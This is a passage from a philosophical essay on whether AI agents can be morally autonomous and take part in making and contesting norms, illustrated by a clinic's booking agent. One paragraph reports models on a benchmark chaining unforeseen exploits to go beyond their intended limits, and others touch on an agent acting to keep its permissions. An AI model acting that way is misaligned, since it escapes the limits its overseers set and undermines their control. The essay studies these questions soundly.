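It isn't even clear that language models fail the condition. The factor most reliably connected with the agent's texting Mr Hale on a particular Tuesday could be a developer's decision the year before, which had nothing to do with clinics. But it could instead be the agent's own processing of the fact that he can't hear the phone, if its behaviour would follow that processing across a wide range of changes. Gudmunsen says that the details of a designed agent's actions can all be traced back to its design. Many details of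 Ann's actions could probably be traced back to her mother, but that doesn't make her mother their most reliable cause.

An agent's history therefore looks more like evidence about its autonomy than a part of it. Beth's case is disturbing largely because the brainwashers removed everything she could have used to object. When an agent has a history like hers, we have good reason to ask what it can still question.

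### Reflection and the ability to do wrong

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) compare current AI systems to people who have grown up under severe oppression. They think these systems can't critically revise the values that developers impose through data, training and feedback, which often contain human biases. They add that choosing for oneself requires worthwhile alternatives. In Joseph Raz's example, a man stuck in a pit can choose to drink a drop of water now or later, but that choice doesn't let him direct his life.

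Every child's first values come from outside, so the comparison with oppression depends on the claim about revision. Taken literally, the claim that models can't reflect on their values is no longer convincing. If the clinic's manager asks her agent what biases it may have picked up in training, it will probably give her a sensible list. It is less certain that the list affects what the agent does. Conversations don't usually change the model, so its reflection usually has no lasting effect on it. This limitation comes from how companies currently run these systems. They could let a model keep its conclusions, or take them into account when they retrain it, though they would want to check the conclusions first.

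An agent that can revise its values may revise them for the worse. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement*, argues that nobody can build an agent that deserves moral praise without accepting this risk. His example is MU14, a maintenance robot at a military base. Frank, a colleague who is slightly drunk and in a bad mood, is blocking a doorway and won't move. MU14 has a built-in taser. Three of its beliefs matter:

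- *A*: using the taser on Frank would clear the doorway.
- *B*: using the taser on Frank in these circumstances would be wrong.
- *C*: it is right to treat B as a good reason not to do it.

If MU14 holds back only because somebody might dismantle it, it behaves well but deserves no praise. To deserve praise, it has to hold something like C and accept the moral rule as binding in itself. But an agent that can accept C after reflection can also reject it. A clever one might have grounds to, since the moral rules people live by are incomplete and sometimes conflict. The manufacturers could prevent this by making C impossible to question, but MU14 would then be good only in the way a well-made tool is good.

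Ryan Tonkens reached a similar conclusion from Kant. White explains in *Autonomous Reboot* that Tonkens thinks a machine would have to be free to act immorally to be a moral agent in Kant's sense, whereas people who work on machine ethics want a machine that never acts immorally. Tonkens adds that engineers who built such an agent to serve human purposes would be treating it merely as a means, which Kant's ethics forbids.

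Many admirable people are, in one sense, unable to do wrong. Doreen felt that you *couldn't* just leave Mr Hale out, and perhaps she really couldn't have brought herself to do it. Nobody would think less of her for that, or say that she wasn't exercising her own judgment. Her inability comes from seeing what is at stake for him, so if he got a relay service and answered as quickly as anyone else, she would stop walking to the shop. An agent with a lock on its values might go on leaving messages even after he no longer needed them.

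So autonomy requires being able to drop a rule that turns out to be mistaken, but not being tempted to taser Frank. This requirement is weaker than Podschwadek's, but it does little to reassure manufacturers, because an agent that can drop a mistaken rule can also drop a sound one by mistake.

### Values that developers write down

Some developers now publish the values they want their models to have. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values on which the document now rests: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject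 to human oversight. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance because, it argues, more capable models need judgment where instructions run out. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to laying down strict rules, and it gives reasons for most of what it asks. A few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one on helping anyone make biological weapons, and Claude is to keep to them even when it can't immediately answer an argument for an exception. Anthropic also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI during the current period. Claude may object to instructions, including Anthropic's, and refuse to take part in something it thinks is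 wrong, but it mustn't resist by deception or sabotage.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, regards design as a form of covert manipulation, but allows that a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible for what it does. "Care about people" leaves more open than "text deaf patients before you ring anyone else", so replacing detailed guidance with five general values seems to bring a design closer to that level of abstraction. However, training may make an abstractly worded value very specific. If developers score many answers for how much care they show, they settle many particular questions about what care involves.

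#### Whether explaining a value makes a difference

For someone worried about deference, an explanation could make a large difference, because it is what separates Wolff's mathematician from his explorer. A model that has learned *why* it should be honest has a reason to consult when a new case comes up, and it could in principle notice that the reason doesn't apply.

But a mathematician who explains a proof risks her colleague finding a hole in it. Developers who train a model on a document until it reliably agrees may face no such risk, because the model may agree whether or not the arguments are any good. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its constitution, where it says that it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document helped produce the endorsement. The same problem arises with Beth, who also approves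 of her new life. Researchers could test whether explanations matter by training models on the same values, with good reasons in some cases and plainly bad ones in others. If the models took in the bad reasons just as readily, the explanations would have worked much like orders. If they kept the values but criticised the bad reasons, that would be some evidence that explaining a value does more than instil it.

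The arguments from design apply even if a developer explains a model's values to it. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that a developer who chooses a model's reasons as well as its values has only manipulated it more thoroughly, and for Gudmunsen the developer would still be the causal source. This counts somewhat against both views, because people normally see a great difference between parents who give their children reasons and parents who drill them. The difference is mainly in what the children can do afterwards.

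#### Whether fixing a limit makes a difference

People often accept fixed limits without giving up their autonomy. A surgeon may promise never to operate on her own family, however sure she feels that an operation would go well, because she knows she would be a poor judge of that. She is using her own judgment when she decides to restrict it in this kind of case. A model could have similar grounds for accepting human oversight. Its training may have gone wrong in ways that neither it nor its developers can detect, and if its values were faulty, its confidence in them might be too.

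The surgeon could reconsider her promise if she stopped being convinced, but developers intend a model's limits to hold even then. Anthropic, for example, says it wants Claude's priority on safety not to depend on Claude's reasoning from its other values. A model that was no longer convinced would do what its developers told it to because they told it to, which Wolff says an autonomous person doesn't do. There are good reasons to want this while nobody can reliably tell a model that has found a real mistake in its rules from one that a stranger has talked into breaking them. But it means that the model isn't autonomous about those matters, and that its developers don't intend it to be.

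How much autonomy this takes away depends on how often the limits apply. A ban on helping with biological weapons will never affect the clinic's waiting list, but faithfulness to what people want affects it constantly because the manager keeps giving the agent instructions. If she tells it to stop texting deaf patients because the replies are a nuisance, it might stop without comment, which would simply be deferring to her. Or it might tell her who will lose their chance of a slot, suggest a less troublesome way of reaching them, and stop only if she insists. It would then have used its own judgment about the patients while accepting that she sets the rule for the waiting list.

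## What it is to take part in making and revising norms

If the clinic's manager insists that the agent stop texting deaf patients, the agent may object, but she sets the rule and the agent follows it. Some philosophers would say that such an agent lacks part of what moral autonomy requires, because it has no part in making the norms it works under. Whether they are right depends on what taking part involves, and people do it in several quite different ways.

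### Five things people do with a norm

On Saturday mornings the clinic sees patients without appointments in the order they arrive. It has no numbered tickets, so the patients keep track of the order themselves.

- *Conforming.* Mr Hale comes in, notes who is already there, and waits until they have all seen the doctor.
- *Applying the norm to a new case.* A woman goes out to feed her parking meter. When she returns, the others have to decide whether she has kept her place.
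- *Enforcing.* A man walks straight up to the desk, and Mr Hale points him to the back of the room.
- *Contesting.* A patient who came by bus says the rule is unfair, because the first bus gets in forty minutes after the doors open. She waits her turn while she argues.
- *Helping to set a new norm.* The patients and the manager agree that anyone coming by bus may phone to hold a place. The following Saturday people go by the new rule and complain when somebody ignores it.

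People can do any of these without the others. A doorman may enforce a dress code he thinks is silly, and a referee may apply the offside rule for twenty years without having a say in it. But the boundaries aren't sharp. If the patients let the woman with the parking meter keep her place, they are applying the old rule but also making a small new one, because the next person who goes out will cite her case.

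Philosophers who connect autonomy with norm-making are usually thinking of contesting norms and helping to set them. Conforming to norms can't be what autonomy requires, since people conform out of habit or fear, and an autonomous person sometimes has to disobey. Applying a norm well takes moral judgment, but that is mostly a matter of grasping moral considerations. Autonomy doesn't seem to require enforcing norms either, since nobody would say that a shy woman who never tells off queue-jumpers fails to govern herself.

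### Agreement in thought and agreement in fact

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a *realm of ends* (also translated as "kingdom of ends"), a union of rational beings under common laws in which everyone treats the others always as ends and never merely as means. Its members make universal laws and are also subject to them. Kant allows for a supreme head who is subject to nobody else's will, but only a being with no needs and unlimited power could hold that position. Duty applies equally to everyone else. Kant thinks sharing in lawmaking gives rational beings dignity, a worth that nothing else could replace, whereas skill and hard work have only a market price.

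In *A Community of Rational Beings*, Pauer-Studer (2016) argues that agreement on common principles is crucial to this idea, and that it can justify Kant's basic principle of law as well as his ethics. But this agreement, like the rest of Kant's lawgiving, happens only in thought. Kant calls the realm of ends "only an ideal" and arrives at it by setting aside people's personal differences and private aims. A person can therefore be one of its lawmakers while alone, without contesting any actual norm or helping to set one.

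Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who took much from Kant, wanted the discussion to actually take place. On his test, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept the consequences of everyone following it. They must be able to do so in a discussion that anyone may join, where anyone may question anything and people face no pressure except from arguments. Habermas doubted that one person could carry out this test alone, because she would tend to imagine other people's interests in her own terms. The clinic's manager might sincerely have concluded that every patient could accept the ring-round, because she had never needed to think about who can hear a phone. In an actual discussion, Mr Hale would soon have corrected her.

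Real discussions fall short of this standard. Some people can't get the morning off, and the manager's job gives her the last word. So people still have to judge partly in their heads, as Kant's lawmakers do, what everyone *could* accept in a better discussion. The advantage of Habermas's approach is that real objections can correct some of their guesses.

Jean Piaget studied how children come to see rules as resting on agreement. For a book published in 1932, he watched Swiss children play marbles, a game that older children taught to younger ones without adults, and asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. According to Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello's *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (2014), he concluded that young children treated the rules as sacred and thought it would be wrong to change them even if everybody wanted to.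 Children were about ten before they accepted a change that the players had agreed to.

Piaget called the younger children heteronomous and the older ones autonomous, terms he took from moral philosophy. His autonomous child has discovered that the rules depend on the consent of the players, including her. Kant's moral law is different, because no vote could amend it.

Agreement is often less explicit than this. Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral Understandings* (2007) presents an "expressive-collaborative" model of morality, in which people work out who is responsible for what and account to one another for it. Walker contrasts this with the idea of morality as a compact theory that any one person could apply. People can set a norm without anybody proposing it. For example, when a father becomes frail, his daughter may start taking him to the clinic because she lives nearest, and after a few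 visits her two brothers regard it as her job.

Walker's approach draws attention to people's unequal shares in this process. The sister does most of the work that the norm requires and had very little say in it. For Walker, an arrangement should be able to survive when everyone sees clearly how it came about and who bears its burdens. If the sister asks why she always does the work, and her brothers can only answer that she always has, their arrangement probably won't survive.

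### Holding one another to a norm

An agreement achieves little unless people can hold one another to it. When a man is standing on a woman's foot, she can point out that it hurts, which gives anyone who could help a reason to do so, including a bystander who might push him off. She can also demand that he get off her foot. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls the reason this gives him a *second-personal reason*, because it depends on her authority to make the demand. Promises create such reasons too. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, a man who has promised a woman butter has more than a good reason to bring it, because she now has the authority to demand it and he is accountable to her if he forgets.

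Darwall adds, in the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, that whenever people make an agreement, they already presume a basic authority to make claims on one another. If so, this authority can't come from an agreement, and at least one part of morality has to be in place before anyone can make norms together.

His account also explains how the patient who came by bus differs from a suggestion box. The manager may reject her proposal, but if the manager walks away while she is still speaking, the patient can fairly complain that the manager owed her an answer.

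The American philosopher Robert Brandom finds something similar in all conversation. He compares it to a game in which every player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. If a patient says "I was here before him" about a man who arrived at nine, the others take her to be committed to having arrived before nine, and may ask her to back it up. She is free not to say it, but she can't choose what it commits her to.

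Brandom uses this to explain how people can bind themselves. If a person could decide afterwards what her promise had required, she would never have promised anything, so other people must have some say in what it required. They don't have the final say either, because she is also keeping score on them. He compares the process to common law, in which judges apply earlier decisions, develop them a little by doing so, and leave their own decisions for later judges to assess.

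### Children who make their own rules

Psychologists have tested Piaget's claims by letting children make rules. Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Developing Understanding of the Conventionality of Rules*, put 240 German children into groups of three, half of the groups aged five and half aged seven. Each group got a box of ropes, wooden blocks and marbles. An experimenter asked half the groups to invent a game. She let the other groups explore the box, then taught each one a game that one of the first groups had invented, so both sets of children had the same rules. A hand puppet then asked each child to teach it the game, broke one of the rules, and suggested four changes, such as playing with one's feet because of broken arms.

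The children defended rules they had invented about as often as rules they had learned from the adult. Among the five-year-olds, 47 per cent of those who had invented a game protested when the puppet broke a rule, as did 58 per cent of those who had learned one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the five-year-olds who had invented a game were more willing to let its rules change. On a scale from −2 (no changes allowed) to 2 (changes allowed), they averaged 1.28 and the others 0.29. The seven-year-olds averaged about 0.65 in both conditions.

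So five-year-olds already accept the kind of changes that Piaget's children accepted only at ten, provided the rules are their own. Göckeritz and colleagues suggest that Piaget's younger children mainly doubted their right to change rules made by older people. More surprisingly, the seven-year-olds were stricter about their own rules than the five-year-olds were about theirs. Hardecker and colleagues think older children may take their agreements with one another more seriously, or may be prouder of what they invent. It is also unclear what made the younger inventors flexible. Children who had gone along with someone else's idea weren't significantly less flexible than the child who had thought of it, so taking part, or knowing where the rules came from, may have been enough.

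In an earlier experiment, Göckeritz and colleagues gave groups of three five-year-olds a marble run about four metres long, which worked only if each child did a different job. The children could win prizes by getting marbles into a red bucket, and no adult told them how. After two days of play, the researchers put each of these 18 children with two newcomers. The experienced children had hardly ever used phrases like "that's how one must do it" among themselves, but they began to use them when teaching the newcomers.

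Two episodes show the difference between proposing a norm and setting one. In one group, a boy declared that any marble that missed the bucket had to go back to the start. This could only reduce the group's prizes, but the other boys went along with it, and all three later taught it to their newcomers as a rule. In another group, a girl proposed waiting until there were four marbles before moving them to the measuring tube. Her teammates refused, and she didn't pass the idea on. These are anecdotes, as Göckeritz and colleagues acknowledge, but they fit the view that a norm needs other people's acceptance.

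Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues (2016) tested this more directly in *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms*. Sixty-four three-year-olds sat at a table with four puppets, one of which proposed a rule, for instance that a toy ladybird may sleep in one box but not in the other. Later a puppet put the ladybird in the forbidden box. If that puppet had agreed to the rule, the children objected that it was breaking a rule, on average in 0.94 trials out of four. The average was below 0.2 if the puppet had disagreed, had been asleep during the discussion, or had said it wasn't playing.

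In a second experiment, each of 32 children joined eight puppets in favouring a rule that one other puppet opposed. The children hardly protested, whoever broke the rule. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds think a norm needs unanimous support. That may be too strong, because the children did object slightly more often when the offender had agreed to the rule (in 0.44 trials on average, compared with none when the offender was the dissenter). With only 16 children in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

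More recent evidence complicates this picture. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) had 128 five-year-olds make up a way to play with a toy, some with puppet partners and some alone. A new puppet then played with it the "wrong" way. The children protested about equally often in every condition, including when they had made up the rule alone, even though the new puppet had not agreed to anything. Three-year-olds also protested, but less. So a child who says "you mustn't do it like that" may just think she has found the right way to play, without having any agreement in mind.

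All these children were making rules for games, and Hardecker and colleagues wonder whether children can create *moral* norms at all. *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial but not selfish sharing norms* comes closer to an answer. Its 48 participants, aged three and five, could adopt a generous or a selfish rule for sharing things out. According to the title, they agreed to and enforced the generous rule but not the selfish one. Apparently even small children don't think that agreeing on something is always enough to make it a rule.

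### Whether a hermit is missing anything

*Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or agrees to. A realist could argue that norm-making has no place in an account of moral autonomy:

1. People find moral truths and do not make them.
2. A person is morally autonomous if she recognises enough of these truths by her own judgment and lives by them.
3. She can do that with nobody else around.
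4. So she can be morally autonomous without taking part in making norms.

A woman shipwrecked on an island might leave the seabirds' eggs alone because she has plenty to eat, and tend her dead sister's grave because she promised to. She would seem to govern herself by her own moral judgment as well as anyone on the mainland does. Kant could agree, since she can regard herself as a lawmaker in the realm of ends even when she is alone. *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (Korsgaard, 2007), a reply to Darwall, suggests that the second person can also be found within the agent, so a hermit could make demands on herself and answer to them.

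Brandom's account raises a difficulty here, because nobody is keeping score of the castaway's commitments. If she resolves never to take an egg and then makes an exception every time she wants an omelette, nobody will tell her that she has broken her resolution. But she can notice it herself, because she learned to keep promises among other people before the shipwreck. Somebody who had grown up alone might never have learned what it is to bind herself to anything. That gives some reason to think that people need to take part in a community's norms to *become* autonomous, though it doesn't follow that they have to keep taking part to remain so.

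The realist's argument is most convincing for wrongs like cruelty. Many other moral truths, even if they are fixed, leave people a great deal to settle together. Breaking a promise may always be wrong, but that doesn't settle whether "I'll see what I can do" is a promise, or whether a man who promised to repay a loan on Friday has broken his word if the bank was shut until Monday. Schmidt and Tomasello, in *Young Children Enforce Social Norms*, describe norms that help to create what they govern, in the form "X counts as Y in context C". Raising a hand counts as a bid at an auction and as a request to speak in a classroom. Thomas Aquinas, who believed in fixed moral truths, similarly held in the thirteenth century that natural law requires people to punish wrongdoers but leaves them to work out the punishments.

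Queues are similar. It is unfair to offer cancelled appointments only to patients who can hear a phone, even if the patients agree to it. But the clinic could fairly offer them to whoever has waited longest or whoever is most ill, or combine the two criteria in many ways. The clinic needs one rule for everybody, so no patient can settle which rule to use just by thinking about it alone.

A realist can accept all this and still ask why an autonomous person has to help settle it. A woman who moves to a new country can learn what counts as a promise there and keep her word as conscientiously as anyone, though neither she nor most of her neighbours made these conventions. This seems a good reply to the view that autonomy requires making the norms one lives under. It is less effective against the weaker claim that she needs to be able to contest them. If she thinks the Saturday queue is unfair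 and nobody will listen, she has to go along with it or do without a doctor, so she can live by her own judgment less than before, even though that judgment is no worse.

Even so, it would be strange to say that the women who campaigned for the vote had no moral autonomy until they won it. They lacked opportunities to put their moral judgment into effect. Taking part in norm-making therefore doesn't seem to be a condition of moral autonomy in the way that grasping moral considerations and responding directly to them are. But for nearly every autonomous person who lives with others, it greatly affects how far she can run her life by her own judgment.

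Realists also have their own reason to want other people involved. If there are moral truths to find, a person who has to answer objections will probably find more of them. Peter, for example, is committed to equality but still needs women to point out sexism he has missed.

### The reformer nobody agrees with

Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in colonial Pennsylvania, spent years telling other Quakers that owning slaves was a sin. In 1738 he went to their yearly meeting with a bladder of red juice hidden in a hollowed-out book, ran a sword through it, and splashed the people nearby. The Quakers disowned him. Twenty years later, a few months before he died, they decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves.

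Lay was already right about slavery in 1738, since it was as cruel then as when people later came to agree with him. So a moral norm can be valid before people agree to it. Habermas can accept this because his test is whether *everyone affected* could accept a norm, and the enslaved people, who weren't consulted, would certainly have objected. Slaveholding would also have failed Walker's test, since it depended on keeping its victims from being heard. Darwall can say that enslaved people had the authority to demand their freedom even if no owner recognised that authority. Brandom denies that either a single scorekeeper or a whole community has the last word, so on his view Lay could be right even if everyone around him disagreed.

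Lay also refused to eat meat. Habermas's test gives him much less support here, because animals can't take part in any discussion, however free and fair. Someone might speak for them, but the others would have to judge how well she did it without being able to ask the animals. If Lay was right about meat, it is hard to see how what the participants in a discussion would accept could make him right. The realist's simpler explanation is that he was right because killing the animals was wrong.

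But even a reformer who is right can't set a norm by himself. Lay could contest slaveholding, refuse to have anything to do with it, and offer his fellow Quakers a better rule, but he couldn't make them adopt it, just as the girl at the marble run couldn't make her teammates wait for four marbles. Autonomy doesn't seem to depend on other people in this way. Lay was governing himself by his own moral judgment just as fully in the year the Quakers expelled him as in the year they came to agree with him.

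## Whether a machine could take part in making norms

The Quakers could disown Benjamin Lay only because he was a member. If the clinic's agent tells the manager every Friday that her rule for cancelled slots is unfair, she can ignore it, reconfigure it or stop paying for it, but she can't expel it, because it doesn't belong to a group as Lay did. Some philosophers think no machine ever could. They give quite different reasons, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

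### Whether people could give a machine standing

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio argues that language models don't take part in normative practices at all. Roughly:

1. To take part, an agent must be able to commit itself to something, which requires a position among others who can challenge its commitments and hold it to them.
2. No fact about a system considered on its own can put it in such a position.
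3. When people talk to a language model, only the people occupy one. They decide whether its output is correct, they answer for what happens if somebody acts on it, and the output has no standing until one of them takes it up.
4. So the model doesn't take part, however capable it is.

In Brandom's terms, people keep score on the model, but the model does not keep score on them. On this view, if the agent writes that the ring-round is unfair and the manager deletes the message unread, nobody has objected. If she reads it and disagrees, she has considered an objection, but the message counts as one only because she treated it as one.

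Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could show that a model has standing, because standing is a position and not an ability. Many positions work this way. For example, a person who judges wisely is not a magistrate until somebody appoints her.

But people do appoint magistrates, so the argument rules out less than it seems to. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position in a normative practice. He denies only that a machine could gain one just by becoming more capable. Models may also keep score. The clinic's agent can point out that the manager told patients on Monday she would review the rule by Thursday, and that it is now Friday. Fenoglio would call this one more output for people to assess, since the agent has no position from which to hold her to anything. If so, the agent still lacks a position, but people could give it one.

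Suppose the clinic tries to give the agent standing by requiring the manager to answer any objection it makes in writing. This might not be enough. The law already requires her to respond to the fire alarm, but she owes that response to the people in the building, not to the alarm, and she might likewise owe her written answers only to the patients. Yet an ombudsman also has a right to answers for the public's sake, and an ombudsman clearly takes part in shaping rules. Unlike the alarm, an ombudsman can defend a complaint, drop it after getting a good answer, and get into trouble for making a foolish one.

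Someone's usefulness to other people can be enough to give her standing, provided she can answer for how she uses that standing. A machine would have a stronger claim to standing if people owed it an answer for its own sake, as they owe one to a patient.

### Accountability and persistence

Fenoglio doubts that a language model can answer for anything. In his view it has no stake in what it says, whereas a person who takes part in a practice bears the consequences when others stop trusting her. For example, if a patient lies about when she arrived, nobody will believe her the following Saturday. He cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models pursuing a goal on a benchmark chained exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond their intended limits. People had set the goal and the limits, and people detected, contained and answered for the breach.

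The manager can also take things away from the agent, such as its permission to fill slots without her approval. If the agent acts to keep that permission, it has a stake she can use to control its conduct, whether or not it would mind the loss. Sanctions do more than control conduct, though. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, acknowledges that robots can't be hurt by blame or feel guilty. People whom a robot has wronged may therefore have nobody to forgive, and may look for a scapegoat.

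An agent can be accountable even if it has little to lose. A surgeon about to retire may not care what the medical council thinks of her, but the council can still call her in, and she still owes it an explanation. A stake mainly gives other people assurance, because they believe a promise more readily if the person making it would lose something by breaking it. People could get some of that assurance by testing a machine, but they also trust a lift because engineers have tested it, without thinking that the lift has promised anything. Unlike a lift, an accountable machine would have to recognise when a demand is made of it and either meet the demand or explain why not. A language model can already produce the explanation, but it is harder to identify the agent that the demand applies to.

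Suppose that on Monday the agent promises Mr Hale the next slot. By Thursday a new run of the model is handling the bookings with no record of the promise, and in the spring the clinic switches to another company's model. Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar, in *Artificial Persons*, make persistence a condition of being a person. They think that a model running for only a few minutes could in principle have feelings, but they doubt that it could be a person, because a person holds commitments and aims over a life. They therefore don't consider bare models as candidates, since the software around a model would have to supply memory, stable dispositions and continuity of commitments.

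A saved note would be enough for Thursday. The spring is harder. When a manager leaves, her successor keeps the promises she made on the clinic's behalf. The agent's promise to Mr Hale could outlast the agent in the same way, but then it would be the clinic's promise, which the agent had only written down. For the promise to be the agent's own, something that recognisably continues the agent would have to treat it as binding. If the company runs the same agent in four hundred clinics, somebody will also have to decide whether one copy's promise binds the others.

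These obstacles are serious for the agents most companies run today, but they come mainly from how companies store, copy and replace the software. A company that wanted a longer-lived agent could build one.

### Whether a machine could change its mind as people do

Norms change, and anyone who helps to make them has to be able to change too. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, doubts that machines could do this in a way people could follow. She starts from the view that ethics is always a work in progress, so there is no final answer to the question of how to live that a clever enough system could find. People revise their answers partly because something surprises them. By surprise she means that something makes them reconsider the world or their own place in it, not the everyday failure to predict what happens. Lay had kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw how planters treated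 the people they enslaved.

Delacroix thinks that surprise of this kind depends on habit. Habits give people their sense of how things are and ought to be. They are partly bodily, so breaking one, such as smoking, can hurt. A computer can detect that its prediction was wrong, and engineers can design it to seek unusual data. But it has no habits in this sense, so she expects it to revise its moral views by cognitive processes alone. Because people and machines would change by different mechanisms, their moral outlooks would diverge, probably until neither could make sense of the other.

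The last step of the argument is doubtful. Two jurors may change their minds for different reasons, one because a witness made her cry and the other because the times on two receipts didn't match. They can still deliberate together, since each can tell the other what she noticed. If a machine can give reasons that people can assess, it may not matter much that it never felt disoriented. If it can't, people have good grounds for leaving it out of their discussions because nobody can follow it, not because it lacks habits.

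Delacroix wrote before today's language models existed, and she expected machines to adapt too easily and leap ahead of people. In one respect these models have the opposite problem, because conversations don't usually change them permanently. A participant who can be persuaded one day but has forgotten by the next isn't much use in a long argument about a rule. Developers could change this, but they would then have to worry about who was influencing the models.

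She is more persuasive when she argues that machines that learn values by watching what people do will tend to reinforce the status quo, because they are unlikely to recognize the significance of an isolated act of civil disobedience. Among the Quakers of 1738, such a machine would have observed many respectable people tolerating slavery and one man, Benjamin Lay, protesting it with a bladder of red juice. A language model learns from arguments as well as conduct, so it could also have read Lay's book against slavery, though it might have given the book no more weight than its small share of the training text.

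#### Moral holidays

Delacroix is at least as worried about people as about machines. She borrows the phrase "moral holidays" from the philosopher William James for times when people stop asking how they ought to live. If machines took over that question, she warns, the holiday might never end, and people's "moral muscles" would waste away until they could no longer question their own practices. She presents this as a danger to design against and has no measurements of it. For example, if the clinic's agent shared out the slots fairly for ten years, the manager might stop wondering who was losing out, and then nobody would be able to notice when the agent got something wrong.

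This is a reason not to let machines settle norms on people's behalf, but it gives little reason to stop them from contesting norms. Delacroix recommends building systems that advise people and regularly jolt them out of moral inertia, as an agent that kept bringing up Mr Hale would.

### Rawls's two moral powers

The best-developed case for including machines comes from Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, and they take it from Rawls. In his later work, Rawls held that a person counts as a full and equal member of society, in questions of political justice, if she has two *moral powers*:

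- *A capacity for a sense of justice.* She can understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and normally be moved to act from them and not merely in line with them.
- *A capacity for a conception of the good.* She can form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what is worthwhile in her own life, including her projects and her attachments to other people.

Each power would be of little use without the other. A person with only a sense of justice would treat others fairly, but she would have no aims for them to help or hinder, so they would have nothing to justify to her. If she had only a conception of the good, she would pursue her aims and give other people's claims weight only when they served those aims. In the clinic, a sense of justice would let the agent draft a rule that Mr Hale could reasonably accept, and a conception of the good would give him a reason to ask whether the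 agent could accept it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a system that felt nothing could in principle have both. It would then be a person for political purposes, able to make claims on others in its own right. Rawls never mentions sentience as a condition, but they base their argument instead on what each power is for and whether something without feelings could fulfil that function.

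Rawls wanted citizens to act from justice because he was contrasting them with people who observe a truce only while it suits them, and who will defect when the balance of power shifts. A system that kept to fair terms even when it would gain by breaking them wouldn't have this fault, whatever went on inside it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest testing this by putting a system in the majority for some decisions and in the minority for others, and checking whether it stays committed to fair terms in both positions.

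Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because honesty is profitable, shows a limit to this reply. If the agent's fairness were reliable but depended on approval in the same way, it wouldn't be responding directly to anything moral. For making norms, though, the other parties may mostly need the agent to be reliable across a wide range of circumstances, since they have to live with its actions rather than its motives.

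#### Whether anything could be good for it

The second power, the capacity for a conception of the good, is more contentious. A critic may say that nothing can be better or worse for a system that feels nothing, just as a spreadsheet seems no better off showing a profit than a loss. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer with the example of an artist devoted to her work and unconcerned with her own happiness. Rawls could not reasonably say that she lacked a conception of the good. A system might similarly aim to learn all it could or to help the needy, and things would go better or worse for it depending on whether it succeeded.

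The critic can reply that the artist would at least be disappointed if her paintings burned, while the system would feel nothing. Philosophers call this worry *alienation*, the thought that something can't be good for an agent if it means nothing to her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the reasoning behind the worry counts against the critic here. It rests on the idea that people are the authorities on their own good and that philosophers shouldn't overrule them, so it would be odd to overrule a system that can state and revise its aims.

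This is ingenious, but it doesn't settle the matter. One can only be high-handed towards somebody, and the critic doubts that the system is somebody. If I typed "I want to help the needy" into a cell of the spreadsheet, ignoring it wouldn't be paternalism. The system could be different because its aims steer what it does over a long period, in circumstances its designers didn't foresee, and because it sometimes gives one up for a reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask for something like this, and it would show that the system really has aims. But theories of wellbeing disagree about whether having aims is enough to make success good *for* the system, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a political account of persons shouldn't take sides.

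To the objection that training gives a system its conception of the good, they make the usual reply about upbringing.

#### What would follow

They don't think any present system has the two powers, and they doubt that a neural network of the current kind could have them by itself. If later machines do have these powers, it will probably be because developers deliberately built them in.

They also don't think such a machine should simply have the rights of a human citizen. It would differ from people in what makes it one individual, what it needs to go on existing and why it cooperates. They tentatively favour accepting it as a person and then working out afresh what each kind of person owes the other. This would be necessary for voting, for example, because a company could outvote a small town by making ten thousand copies of an agent overnight, all in favour of low business taxes.

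Fenoglio says that people confer standing, while Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe what would make it wrong to withhold it. They could both be right. If they are, a machine with the two powers would have a good claim to standing before anyone had given it, much as the women who campaigned for the vote had a good claim to it before they could vote.

### Compliance, inclusion and domestication

Gogoshin thinks that much of this is more than people expect of one another. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to finish watching a match. The friend's resentment isn't what made breaking the promise wrong, but it stings, and the man will probably turn up next time. He may do so because he promised or because he wants to avoid more resentment. The friend can't tell which, and usually doesn't ask. Gogoshin concludes that practices of praise and blame track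 and train the capacity to comply reliably with moral norms, so a robot with that capacity would be morally responsible and a member of the moral community. Moral autonomy is a more advanced capacity on the same scale, and requiring it of all members would probably exclude many people.

Gogoshin responds to the objection that nobody can sensibly blame a robot by distinguishing being responsible from being a suitable target for active blame. A robot could also apologise, compensate people and promise to reform, at least outwardly.

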